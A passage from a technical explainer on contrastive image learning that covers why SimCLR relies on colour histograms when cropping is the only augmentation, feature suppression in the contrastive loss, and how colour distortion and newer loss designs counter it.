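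| Augmentations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Crop and flip | 3.70 |
| Crop, flip, colour jitter, greyscale and blur | 9.96 |
| Crop, flip, colour jitter, posterisation and affine changes | 10.35 |
| The same, plus greyscale | 9.83 |
| The same, plus blur instead of greyscale | 8.76 |

Posterisation reduces the number of colour levels, and affine changes rotate, shift, scale or slant the image. As on ImageNet, cropping without any colour change did badly. The increase from 3.70% to 9.96% came from adding three operations at once, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from colour. Adding greyscale or blur to the best combination, which already included colour jitter, lowered the score. Moummad and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine detail, such as colour patterns and leaf veins.

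The ranking of augmentations therefore depends partly on which features the test rewards. Linear evaluation on ImageNet rewards features that separate 1,000 classes, most of them objects that keep their identity when their colour changes. *Random Field Augmentations for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) raises the concern that researchers have selected the standard augmentations for ImageNet classification and that the resulting features may do poorly elsewhere. Bordes and colleagues tested SimCLR's features on several other tasks, including counting objects, estimating distances and classifying satellite images. The full set of augmentations clearly helped on some of these tasks, but the benefit was much less obvious on others.

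They also ran a version of SimCLR with Gaussian noise as its only augmentation and a small patch of the same image as its only negative. It reached just 40% on ImageNet but did well on CIFAR-10 and on the satellite images. An ablation evaluated only on those tasks might have ranked the seven augmentations differently.

The 49 scores measure how well a network's features classify objects, not how much the network relies on colour. The role of colour is inferred from which combinations score higher, and this is the most important gap for the conjecture. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the grouping method in *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data*, looked for more direct signs in the first-layer filters of an AlexNet. After training on ordinary colour images, most of the filters responded only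 to colour. After training on Sobel-filtered images, they acted as edge detectors.

Chen and colleagues published no such examination of the network they trained with cropping alone. A direct test would be to recolour one crop in each positive pair after training and count how often the network still matches the pair correctly. If the network relies on colour, its near-perfect accuracy should fall sharply.

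## Why a contrastive loss neglects harder features once an easy one separates the images

Two crops of a photograph usually share the object as well as the colours, so cropping doesn't stop a network from learning both. The colour-histogram conjecture is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why a network that has learned the colours would neglect the object. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2021) offers one based on the form of the loss. The paper treats colour distribution and object class as competing features, which are different properties that both views share and that a network could use to match them. Feature suppression means learning some competing features at the expense of others that are equally present.

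### The two terms of the loss

Multiplying the NT-Xent loss by the temperature τ, and writing the logarithm of the fraction as a difference, splits it into two terms:

$$\tau\,\ell_{i,j} = -\,\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j) \;+\; \tau \log \sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)$$

The first term, the alignment term, falls as the view's output moves towards its partner's. The second, the spreading term, falls as the output moves away from the others in the batch. These are the same two parts as Wang and Isola's alignment and uniformity. Their theorem concerned an unlimited number of negatives, but this split is plain algebra and holds for any batch. In the earlier example with four views, where the positive has a similarity of 0.9 and each negative 0.1, the alignment term is −0.9 and the spreading term is 1.07. Their sum, 0.17, equals the loss, 0.34, multiplied by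 the temperature, 0.5.

Chen, Luo and Li relate the loss's spreading and alignment terms to mutual information, the amount of information that one view's output U provides about the other's, V. Mutual information equals H(U) − H(U|V), where H(U) measures how varied the outputs are and H(U|V) measures how uncertain one output remains once the other is known. The spreading term pushes H(U) up, and the alignment term pushes H(U|V) down. Ten bits of information about colour raise mutual information as much as ten bits about shape.

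The exact formula for spreading the outputs matters little. Chen, Luo and Li tried alternatives that push them towards a chosen distribution, such as a normal distribution. On ImageNet, after 800 epochs with a three-layer projection head, all five versions of the loss scored between 70.5% and 71.3% under linear evaluation.

### How a few shared bits satisfy both terms

Suppose every image carries a random k-bit code that the augmentations leave unchanged and the network can easily read. An encoder can ignore everything else and give each code its own point on the sphere of possible outputs. Both views of an image share a code, so their outputs coincide and the alignment term reaches its minimum. If the points are far apart, the spreading term is low too. Then the only images the encoder can't tell apart are those that happen to share a code.

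In a batch of 1,024 images, chance alone determines how many such images there are:

| Bits in the code | Other images with the same code, on average | Images whose code is unique in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | almost none |
| 10 | 1 | 37% |
| 15 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

With 5 bits of colour information, the encoder cannot tell each image from about 32 others, so learning shape as well would lower the loss a lot. With 15 bits, shape would help only with the 3% of images that share a colour code with another image.

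The same effect appears in the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. In the SimCLR paper, Chen and colleagues derive the gradient with respect to the network's outputs. Let p be the probability that the network assigns to the right partner. The loss pulls a view's output towards its partner's with strength (1 − p)/τ and pushes it away from each negative's with a strength proportional to that negative's probability. The pushing strengths also add up to (1 − p)/τ, so every force is close to zero once p is close to 1.

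In the example with four views, p is 0.71 at a temperature of 0.5, and the pull has a strength of 0.58. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities give a p of 0.9993 and a pull of only 0.007. Whether colour or shape produced those similarities, almost no gradient is then left for learning the other feature. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) makes a similar point, that at a temperature of 0.1 the InfoNCE gradient is close to zero even when the outputs are far from their best arrangement.

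With thousands of negatives and a higher temperature, p stays low however good the outputs are. At a temperature of 0.5, p is only 0.0009 when the partner has a similarity of 1 and each of 8,190 negatives has a similarity of 0. Training can stall in this case too. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the loss changes only when an output moves along the surface of the sphere. When a view's output coincides with its partner's, the pull towards the partner has no component along the surface. When the negatives surround the output evenly, their pushes along the surface cancel. An encoder that spreads the images evenly by colour alone therefore gets hardly any gradient that would make it respond to shape.

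### Why each added bit calls for a larger batch

A larger batch contains more images that share a code, which might reduce the problem. Chen, Luo and Li tested how much this helps by training a ResNet-18 on the spreading term alone. Their inputs were 32 by 32 images with k binary channels in place of red, green and blue. Every pixel of an image had the same values, so each image carried only k bits of information.

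The spreading term stopped improving after a few bits. Larger batches raised this limit, but *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* explains in its appendix that each increase in the number of bits multiplied the batch size needed. Thirty bits would need a batch of more than a billion images.

A contrastive loss can penalise an encoder for missing a bit only if the batch contains images that the encoder cannot already tell apart. Such images are 32 times rarer when the encoder captures 15 bits instead of 10, so keeping them as common takes a batch of 32,768 images instead of 1,024. Each added bit doubles the batch size needed, so 30 bits would take about 1.07 billion images. A batch of the whole ImageNet training set, 1.28 million images, would be enough for only about 20 bits.

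If a contrastive loss can use only a limited number of bits, it matters which bits the network learns first. Chen, Luo and Li consider this one of the main reasons contrastive learning depends so heavily on data augmentation, which can remove uninformative bits.

### What makes a signal cheap

A signal can act as a shortcut for a contrastive loss if both views share it, it separates the images in the batch, and the network learns it easily. A signal that lacks any one of these properties does little harm. An object's position in the frame separates images and is easy to detect, but random cropping changes it between views. A black border around every photograph would be shared and easy to detect, but it would not separate the images. The pseudorandom pixels in Saunshi and colleagues' experiment were shared between views and separated the images, but the ResNet did not learn them.

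With cropping alone, the colour histogram is nearly the same in two views of an image, usually differs between images, and is easy for the network to learn. Object class separates images less well, because several images in a large batch usually belong to the same class, and it is probably harder to learn. Colour distortion makes the two views' colours disagree, so the histogram is less useful for matching them.

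*Easy* has more than one meaning in this literature. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) uses it for features that distinguish examples well, which is the second condition here. It proves, for a simplified model, that an irrelevant feature suppresses the class feature when the irrelevant one varies more and the output has too few dimensions to hold both. In its experiments on handwritten digits with added random bits, more bits made the suppression worse and a larger output reduced it.

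The third condition concerns which features are simple for a network to learn. Researchers on supervised learning have studied this as simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features and rules. Chen, Luo and Li cite two 2020 papers, Hermann and Lampinen's *What Shapes Feature Representations?* and Shah and colleagues' *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, as signs that supervised networks may suppress features too. They note that supervised training resembles a contrastive loss between images and class labels. If supervised networks do suppress features, part of the problem comes from neural networks in general. SimCLR adds a task that many different features can solve, including ones that would not help predict any label.

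Fitting a linear classifier to the outputs of an untrained network can measure how easy a feature is, independently of training. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) did this in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, using Trifeature, a set of artificial images from Hermann and Lampinen. Each image has one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. A linear classifier accurately predicted the colour from the outputs of a randomly initialised encoder.

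### Three experiments with planted signals

Researchers cannot vary the colour cue in real photographs by a known amount, so Chen, Luo and Li added their own signals and controlled the strength of each.

In the first experiment, the researchers overlaid handwritten digits from the MNIST training set on ImageNet photographs. They copied one digit image to nine fixed places on each photograph, then applied SimCLR's usual cropping and colour distortion. They varied the number of distinct digit images from one to all 60,000. If every photograph has the same digit image, the digit doesn't help tell the photographs apart. With many different digit images, it separates the photographs well, and neither cropping nor colour distortion removes it.

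As the number of distinct digit images rose, SimCLR's features became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs. This happened at all three temperatures tested (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), and batch size and the depth of the projection head made almost no difference. The digits barely affected a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet labels, so the digits did not simply hide the objects. They also never became harder to see, so the experiment isolates the second condition, how well a signal separates the images.

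The second experiment varied how prominent a signal was. Each image contained two digits on a 112 by 112 pixel canvas. One digit always measured 20 by 20 pixels, while the other ranged from that size up to 80 by 80. Chen, Luo and Li trained a ResNet-18 with random cropping as the only augmentation, then tested how well a linear classifier could read a single digit of each size. The table gives accuracies in per cent for some of the sizes.

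| Side of the second digit (pixels) | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit, supervised | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| Small digit, SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
| Small digit, SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Second digit, SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Small digit, untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

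At a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to about 20%, close to that of an untrained network. Most of the fall came between 50 and 60 pixels. The lower temperature delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, which fits the idea that a low temperature concentrates training on images the network still confuses.

The larger digit is easier by the linear-classifier measure too. A classifier on an untrained network's features identified the digit with 29.0% accuracy at 80 pixels and 16.5% at 20. Size probably also affects how often the two views share the digit, because a small crop usually contains part of a large digit but often misses a small one altogether.

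SimCLR can handle several objects in an image, and it neglected a digit only when another was much more prominent. In a related test with digits of equal size, its accuracy stayed at about 99% with up to eight digits on the canvas and was 96.4% with sixteen placed at random.

The third experiment comes closest to the toy case with k-bit codes. The researchers drew a random number for each image, wrote it in binary and added one channel per bit, repeating the bit's value at every pixel. SimCLR's augmentations applied only to the red, green and blue channels, so the added bits were identical in both views. They carried no information about the picture's contents.

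A few added bits stopped SimCLR from learning useful features on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 added bits made the network ignore the colour channels completely. Changing the batch size (from 128 to 1,024 on MNIST) or the contrastive loss did not prevent this, and neither did momentum contrast, which keeps a large store of negatives from earlier batches. A lower temperature helped slightly but gave worse features when there were no added bits. BYOL, which uses no negatives, also did worse with added bits in preliminary tests.

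The random bits barely affected a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it. If the code held only the random bits, most of the rebuilt image would be wrong, and the training loss counts those errors. A contrastive loss requires only enough information to tell the images apart.

These experiments show that suppression happens and gets worse as the planted signal becomes more useful for matching. They are weaker evidence about colour in ordinary photographs, because the random bits survive augmentation exactly, whereas two crops have only similar histograms. Chen, Luo and Li also acknowledge that many of their data sets are not fully realistic. Their claim that the colour distribution suppresses object class relies on SimCLR's ablation rather than a new test.

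### A minimal loss can leave a feature out

Robinson and colleagues proved that a network can reach the lowest loss while ignoring shape, so better optimisation need not cure suppression. In their definitions, an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its outputs is the same whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes a feature if images with different values of it always get different outputs.

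Their result is that for every feature there are two encoders with the lowest possible InfoNCE loss, one that suppresses the feature and one that distinguishes it. It rests on these assumptions:

- Several independent features generate each image, and no two combinations of features give the same image.
- The values of each feature are evenly distributed over a sphere with as many dimensions as the encoder's output.
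- The augmentations sometimes leave an image unaltered and never turn two different images into the same view.
- The number of negatives is unlimited, and the encoder can compute practically any function.

The proof builds the encoders directly. Since no two images produce the same view, each view determines its source image, so an encoder can output the value of just one of that image's features, such as colour. Both views of an image then have the same output, so alignment is perfect. Colour is evenly distributed over the sphere, so the outputs are too, and the spreading term is also at its minimum. This encoder suppresses shape, but one that outputs only shape and suppresses colour reaches the same loss.

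The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption, which makes every feature separate the images as finely as the output allows. Few properties of real photographs come close to doing this. The third and fourth assumptions imply that colour distortion would make no difference, because the encoder could always recover the original image and read off its colours. The theorem therefore shows that a low loss does not guarantee good features, but it cannot explain why colour distortion improves them in practice. That improvement must come from limits on what real networks learn.

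Robinson and colleagues also tested for this effect by training 33 encoders on Trifeature with various settings and comparing each one's loss with its errors. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with digits, those with a lower loss likewise tended to make fewer errors on the digits and more on the objects. Because the encoders differed in their training settings, the correlation doesn't show that lowering the loss caused the extra errors, but a lower loss was not a sign that an encoder had learned shape better.

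### Accurate matching with poor features

SimCLR's own results include a similar mismatch with ordinary photographs, since the setting with the highest matching accuracy, 92.1%, gave the worst features.

Chen and colleagues also recorded the entropy of the network's predictions, which helps to connect this mismatch with saturation. Entropy ranges from near 0, when the network puts nearly all its probability on one candidate, to ln 4,096, or about 8.3, when it spreads the probability evenly over all 4,096 candidates. An entropy of 4.5 is equivalent to an even spread over about 90 candidates.

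| Similarity and temperature | Entropy | Equivalent number of candidates | Linear evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, 100 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 57.0 |
| Cosine, 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 59.7 |
| Cosine, 0.1 | 4.5 | 90 | 64.4 |
| Cosine, 0.5 | 8.2 | 3,600 | 60.7 |
| Cosine, 1 | 8.3 | 4,000 | 58.0 |

The best features came from a network whose predictions were far from certain. The networks with the lowest entropy did worse. They had nearly solved the matching task, so they received little gradient. Scores also fall at high entropy, where the network spreads its probability over almost every candidate and the loss barely distinguishes hard negatives from easy ones. Saturation can explain only the decline at low entropy, and even there the temperature affects the entropy directly.

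A comparison of loss functions also suggests that hard negatives matter. Chen and colleagues tested two losses that, unlike NT-Xent, do not weight negatives by how hard they are. These scored 50.9% and 51.6%, rising to 57.5% and 57.9% when harder negatives were selected for them. NT-Xent scored 63.9%.

### Making the matching task harder

If an easy signal is enough to separate the images, harder negatives should force the network to learn other features. Robinson and colleagues tested this on the Trifeature dataset in two ways, by lowering the temperature and by sampling negatives whose representations were similar to the view's. With easy settings, the network represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Hard settings improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour.

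They also prove a theorem about the trade-off. Under similar assumptions, if a view, its partner and all its negatives have the same value of some feature, then every encoder with the lowest loss suppresses that feature. Choosing negatives of the same colour as the view thus pushes the network to learn shape but also to discard colour. In a survey of remedies, *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes a method that takes a view's negatives from its own cluster of similar examples. This method may likewise discard the features that the cluster shares.

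Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification to try to avoid the trade-off. It alters the network's outputs rather than the images. For each view, it moves the partner's output a distance ε away from the view's output and every negative's output the same distance towards it. These are the small shifts that raise the loss most, and they weaken whatever feature the network is currently using to separate the positive from the negatives. The network then trains on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss after the shifts, which encourages it to keep that feature while learning others.

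This means subtracting ε from the positive's similarity and adding ε to each negative's, which takes two lines of code and almost no extra computing time. With four views, a temperature of 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, a positive similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.8, negative similarities of 0.1 become 0.2, and the loss rises from 0.34 to 0.47. The gap between positive and negatives must be 2ε wider for the altered loss to fall to the same level as the original, so the gradient fades later.

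On Trifeature, the method improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real images were smaller. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1% at the best ε, averaged over five runs of an improved version of momentum contrast. On lung images, the learned features explained 61.5% of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 56.6%, but some of the other improvements were not statistically significant. The gain on ImageNet100 was probably small partly because the standard augmentations had already removed the signals that were easiest to use from the photographs.

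*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) proposes training in stages, so that each stage learns features that the earlier ones missed without damaging what they learned.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, replace the contrastive loss altogether. They treat each image in a batch as a class with two members, its two views. Their loss uses the ratio of how far apart the classes lie to how much the two views of each class disagree, summed over the directions of the output space. An adjustable constant keeps the ratio finite when the views agree perfectly. They prove that an encoder with the best possible score preserves a chosen number of the strongest shared features. The proof requires each output dimension to vary equally and independently of the others, which the formula for the loss does not impose. The guarantee also covers only the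 strongest features, so it might not cover a weak feature that matters for a later task.

Their evidence is thin so far. In a simulation, each example had two informative numbers and 16 random ones, and the augmentation added a little noise to all of them. The random numbers could therefore still identify an example without revealing its class. In the single run they report, the new method reached 85.3% accuracy and SimCLR 58.0%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained both methods on images of white blood cells, fine-tuned the networks to recognise a rare leukaemia, and tested them on 24 patients. The new method classified 18 correctly (75%) and SimCLR 16 (67%).

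*Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) changes the task so that separating the images is not enough. The encoder has to keep everything about one view that helps to predict the other. To check this, Wang and colleagues train a second network to transform one distribution into another by moving its points gradually. They prove that the average movement at the halfway stage is zero everywhere only if the two distributions are identical. The training loss therefore penalises any such movement between two predictions of the first view, one made from the whole second view and one from the encoder's summary of it.

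To compare the methods, they planted a random patch, different for each image, in the top left corner of every picture. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR's loss quickly fell almost to zero. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, SimCLR's linear evaluation score dropped from 70.2% to 10.0%, chance level. The new method scored 52.2% with the patch, and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, scored 56.1%, both slightly more than without it.

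Wang and colleagues did not design their method to beat SimCLR in ordinary conditions. On STL-10 without the patch, it scored 49.8%, about 20 points below SimCLR. It also requires training a second network.

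## What colour distortion changes and what it leaves

Unlike the remedies above, which change the loss or the training task, colour distortion alters the views before they reach the encoder, so two crops of one photograph no longer have reliably similar colours. Chen and colleagues publish the operation as a few lines of code, and its steps affect a colour histogram in different ways.

### The steps in order

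Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1. For each view, the program applies colour jitter with a probability of 0.8. Jitter makes four changes, each with a random setting that is the same for every pixel in the view. A strength s, 1 by default, determines how large the changes can be.

1. Brightness: the program adds a number between −0.8s and 0.8s to every value. The histogram of intensities slides up or down and keeps its shape.
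2. Contrast: it multiplies each value's distance from the channel's average by a factor between 1 − 0.8s and 1 + 0.8s. At full strength, the histogram can shrink to a fifth of its width or grow to almost twice its width.
3. Saturation: it multiplies the saturation of each pixel, which is how far its colour is from grey, by a factor from the same range. A red becomes duller or more vivid but stays red.
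4. Hue: it moves every colour the same distance around the colour circle, by up to 0.2s of a full turn in either direction. The hue histogram rotates without changing shape.

The program then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. Adding 0.8 to the brightness pushes every value above 0.2 past 1, so a strong shift can turn large parts of a picture white.

Finally, the program converts the view to greyscale with probability 0.2, whether or not it has already jittered the view's colours. It replaces each pixel's three values with their weighted average, copied into all three channels. This removes hue and saturation but leaves the pattern of light and dark.

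Each step of colour distortion applies one rule to the whole view, so pixels that had the same colour before still match each other afterwards. Outlines stay in place but can disappear. In greyscale, a pure red and a dark green with a green value of 0.51 both become a grey of about 0.30, so the boundary between them vanishes. Most boundaries in a photograph also involve a difference in brightness, so they survive, as does most texture, such as dark bricks between lines of pale mortar.

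### How often the colours of two views still agree

The program draws separate settings for the two views of a pair. The two probabilities in the code imply the following mix of pairs.

| The two views | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Both in colour, both jittered | 41 |
| Both in colour, one jittered | 20 |
| Both in colour, neither jittered | 3 |
| One in colour, one grey | 32 |
| Both grey | 4 |

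In about a third of pairs, the encoder has to match a grey view to a coloured one, so hue doesn't help. When both views have been jittered, their hues can shift in opposite directions and end up as much as two fifths of the hue circle apart. Based on the hue step alone, about 31% of all pairs have both views in colour and within a tenth of the circle of each other. Colour therefore remains a usable cue for some pairs but is missing or misleading for most.

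The five-bin example shows how a misleading cue affects the loss. The second crop of image A is 0.6 red, 0.3 yellow and 0.1 green. At full strength, hue jitter can shift every colour by up to a fifth of the hue circle, which is one bin. The table compares the shifted crop with its unshifted partner and with image B. As before, the loss uses two identical crops of B and a temperature of 0.5.

| Shift of A's second crop | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue | Purple | Similarity to partner | Similarity to B | Loss |
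|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.983 | 0.592 | 0.65 |
| One bin towards yellow | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.301 | 0.978 | 2.17 |
| One bin towards purple | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.461 | 0.205 | 0.79 |

After a shift towards yellow, the program confidently picks the wrong image, and its loss is about twice the 1.10 it would get by guessing. After a shift towards purple, the right partner still scores highest, because image B has little red and no purple. If the three cases are equally likely, the average loss is 1.20, so matching by histogram is slightly worse than guessing.

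A network might get around the shift by comparing the shapes of the histograms, whatever colour they start from. This hardly helps in the example, where the best alignment gives a similarity of 0.983 with the partner and 0.978 with image B, because both pictures have one dominant colour and a little of its neighbours. Shape would be more useful for a photograph with an unusual palette, such as two strong colours on opposite sides of the circle, so jitter weakens the histogram as a cue but doesn't eliminate it.

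### Stronger distortion with and without labels

Chen and colleagues trained two ResNet-50s at each strength of colour distortion, one with SimCLR and one directly on the ImageNet labels. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. AutoAugment is a set of augmentations that other researchers found by searching for those that improve supervised training.

| Strength of colour distortion | SimCLR | Supervised |
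|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6 | 77.0 |
| 1/4 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| 1, plus blur | 64.5 | 75.4 |
| AutoAugment instead | 61.1 | 77.1 |

SimCLR's accuracy rises by 3.6 points from the weakest to the strongest colour distortion, and by another 1.3 when blur is added. With the same changes, the supervised network's accuracy falls by 1.3 points and then by another 0.3. AutoAugment gives the supervised network its best score, but SimCLR scores lower with it than with cropping and half-strength colour distortion.

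In the published code, the strength s changes only the jitter, so the probability of greyscale stays at 0.2 at every strength. At a strength of 1/8, hue moves by at most 9 degrees out of 360 and brightness by at most 0.1, yet SimCLR scores 59.6%. Adding colour distortion to cropping raises the score by about 23 points, so most of that benefit seems to come from greyscale and very mild jitter. The table doesn't separate their effects, but experiments that remove each in turn can.

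The supervised decline is partly a result of short training. The networks in the table trained for 90 epochs, and Chen and colleagues report longer supervised runs in an appendix. At 500 epochs, a ResNet-50 scored 76.2% with cropping alone, 76.5% with colour distortion added and 76.7% with blur added as well. At 1,000 epochs, the three scores were 75.8%, 75.2% and 76.4%. A network four times as wide did slightly better with colour distortion than without it. So stronger colour distortion doesn't necessarily harm supervised training, but in these experiments it changed accuracy by at most about a point.

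Labels make the difference because they already penalise reliance on colour. A supervised network has to give a black Labrador and a yellow Labrador the same label, and a red fire engine and a red postbox different ones. Using colour lowers the supervised loss only where colour indicates the class, as yellow does for a lemon. Distorting colour therefore removes a sometimes useful clue and corrects a reliance on colour that the labels already largely prevent.

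SimCLR's loss, in contrast, rewards telling the two Labradors apart by colour, because they are negatives of each other. Only the augmentations can make colour a poor way to do this.

Supervised training doesn't protect colour information from distortion, however. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, point out that a supervised network also has to give the same answer for every augmented copy of a picture, so it learns to ignore what the augmentations change.

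### What the representation and the projection retain

If colour distortion erased colour from the network, nobody could tell from the encoder's output whether an input had been grey. Chen and colleagues tested this by training small networks to identify how a view had been altered, using either the representation h or the projection z. For rotation, noise and the Sobel filter, they added the alteration to SimCLR's usual training. Both h and z had 2,048 numbers, so a difference in size can't explain the results. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

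| What the small network identifies | Chance | From h | From z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Which of four rotations | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or noisy | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

Chance accuracy in the first row is 80% because a fifth of the views are grey, and always answering "colour" would be right for the rest.

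In the last three rows, h contains far more information about the alteration than z does, and z contains almost none about rotation. This supports the guess by Chen and colleagues that the loss removes information from z that h can keep.

*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) describes the same division of labour geometrically. As the settings of an augmentation vary, the representation of a single photograph moves over a surface. The training objective requires all the points on that surface to have nearly the same projection. The head can achieve this by flattening the directions in which the surface extends, so the encoder doesn't have to. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that the matrix of a linear projection head had only a few large eigenvalues, so it kept a few directions of h and nearly discarded the rest.

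The first row fits less well, because a small classifier can still detect greyscale from z with 97.4% accuracy. One possible reason is that the loss requires only that partners be closer to each other than to the negatives. A slight but consistent difference between greyscale and colour outputs would then raise the loss little, but the classifier could still detect it.

This test also measures only whether the features indicate that a view has colour, not which colours it contains. A single number that is near zero for grey pictures would be enough to pass it.

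### How much colour trained features contain

We can't answer that question with linear evaluation on ImageNet either. Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* that networks with similar scores on ordinary tasks can differ substantially in how their features respond to changes in the input.

The most direct measurement comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18 with SimSiam, a method that rewards agreement between views, and varied the strength of the colour jitter. They then estimated how much information the features shared with each image's red, green and blue histograms. The features shared less when the jitter was stronger. This fits the conjecture, which predicts that features hold more colour information when the two views' colours agree. The evidence is indirect for SimCLR, because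 SimSiam has no negatives to separate by colour.

They also tested whether the features distinguish one set of colours from another. They rearranged each image's three colour channels into one of six orders, for example by swapping red and blue, and trained a linear classifier on the frozen features to identify the order. It was right 24.7% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. Together with the first row of the previous table, this suggests that after training with colour distortion, a classifier can easily tell from the features whether a picture is in colour but can tell little about which colours it has. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different training methods and classifiers.

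In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) tested how much features rely on colour by removing it at test time. They trained one set of features with SimSiam's usual colour distortion, which is the same kind as SimCLR's, and another with a milder jitter that changes colours only as a change of lighting would. A classifier using the usual features identified flowers with 92.7% accuracy on colour photographs and 89.5% on grey versions, so those features needed very little colour to recognise a flower. With the milder jitter, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 21.4%, though part of that drop may come from unfamiliarity with grey images, which the milder training did not include.

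Colour invariance lowers accuracy where colour identifies the class. On 32 by 32 pixel photographs of flowers, Zini and colleagues measured 30.0% accuracy with the usual colour distortion and 36.5% with no colour augmentation.

Other kinds of training keep more colour. Networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of images, for example, have to predict the colour of those parts. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to identify which of 30 alterations, if any, an image had undergone, using the frozen features of six large models. SimCLR's features allowed 93.1% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing, so they retained a great deal of information about how a picture looked. But they were fairly insensitive to changes in hue, saturation and brightness, and less sensitive than features from models that fill in hidden parts. *Beyond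 Color Geometry* (2026) compares eleven image networks with human judgements of colour and also ranks two networks trained this way highest.

The evidence is mixed on whether contrastive features rely on colour more than supervised ones. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* reports that they do. It compared ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 by finding the four images with the most similar features to each test image, then measuring how far their hue histograms were from the test image's. The average distance was 28.6 for SimCLR and 33.2 for the supervised network, so SimCLR's neighbours were closer in colour.

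That comparison covers only 265 images, and the way they were chosen favours the result. For each image, all three contrastive networks in the study gave the same wrong answer and the supervised network was right. Such a set is likely to contain many images whose colours misled the contrastive networks. On the study's full test set, by contrast, SimCLR lost less accuracy than the supervised network, dropping 1.2 points against 2.2 under colour jitter and 4.4 against 5.4 in greyscale.

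Two other studies found more colour information in supervised features than in self-supervised ones. In *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2020), Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales reconstructed images from the features of 13 self-supervised ResNet-50s and one supervised one. The supervised network's reconstructions had clearly more accurate colours, especially in the red and blue channels. They suspect that heavy colour distortion during self-supervised training is the reason, but they used published networks whose training differed in many ways. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that a supervised network learned many more colour features than a contrastive one.

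Contrastive features trained with colour distortion probably contain less colour information than supervised features. This is consistent with the shortcut conjecture, which concerns training with cropping alone.

### Signals that survive distortion

Features do not need to lose colour information to recognise objects well. Lee and colleagues added a second training task in which a network had to predict from the features of two views how their crop positions and colour settings differed, so the features had to keep some information about position and colour. Adding this task to SimSiam raised accuracy at telling apart the six channel orders from 24.7% to 60.5%. Adding it to SimCLR raised accuracy on flowers from 56.2% to 64.3% and left accuracy on STL-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, about the same (84.9% and 85.0%).

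Colour distortion makes one easy signal, colour, unreliable. It doesn't determine what the network uses instead, because the loss is unchanged and contains no information about object categories. Outlines and textures survive the distortion, and recognising them helps to identify objects. But any other easy signal that survives can replace colour, as handwritten digits did when Chen, Luo and Li overlaid them on photographs.

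## Theories of why cropping and colour distortion work together

Several groups have tried to explain why cropping and colour distortion together lead a contrastive network to recognise objects, mostly by proving theorems about simplified images. Their explanations differ on whether the network discards a property that the augmentations alter, such as colour, or keeps using it alongside others.

### Content and style

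One explanation comes from *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). The paper divides the properties of an image into content, which augmentation never changes, and style, which it may change. It proves that, under certain assumptions, training recovers all of the content and discards the style.

In their model, a list of hidden factors determines each image, such as the class, position and hue of an object. A rendering function f turns the factors into an image x = f(c, s), where c is the content and s the style. The second view, x̃, has the same c but an altered s. The encoder g is trained to minimise

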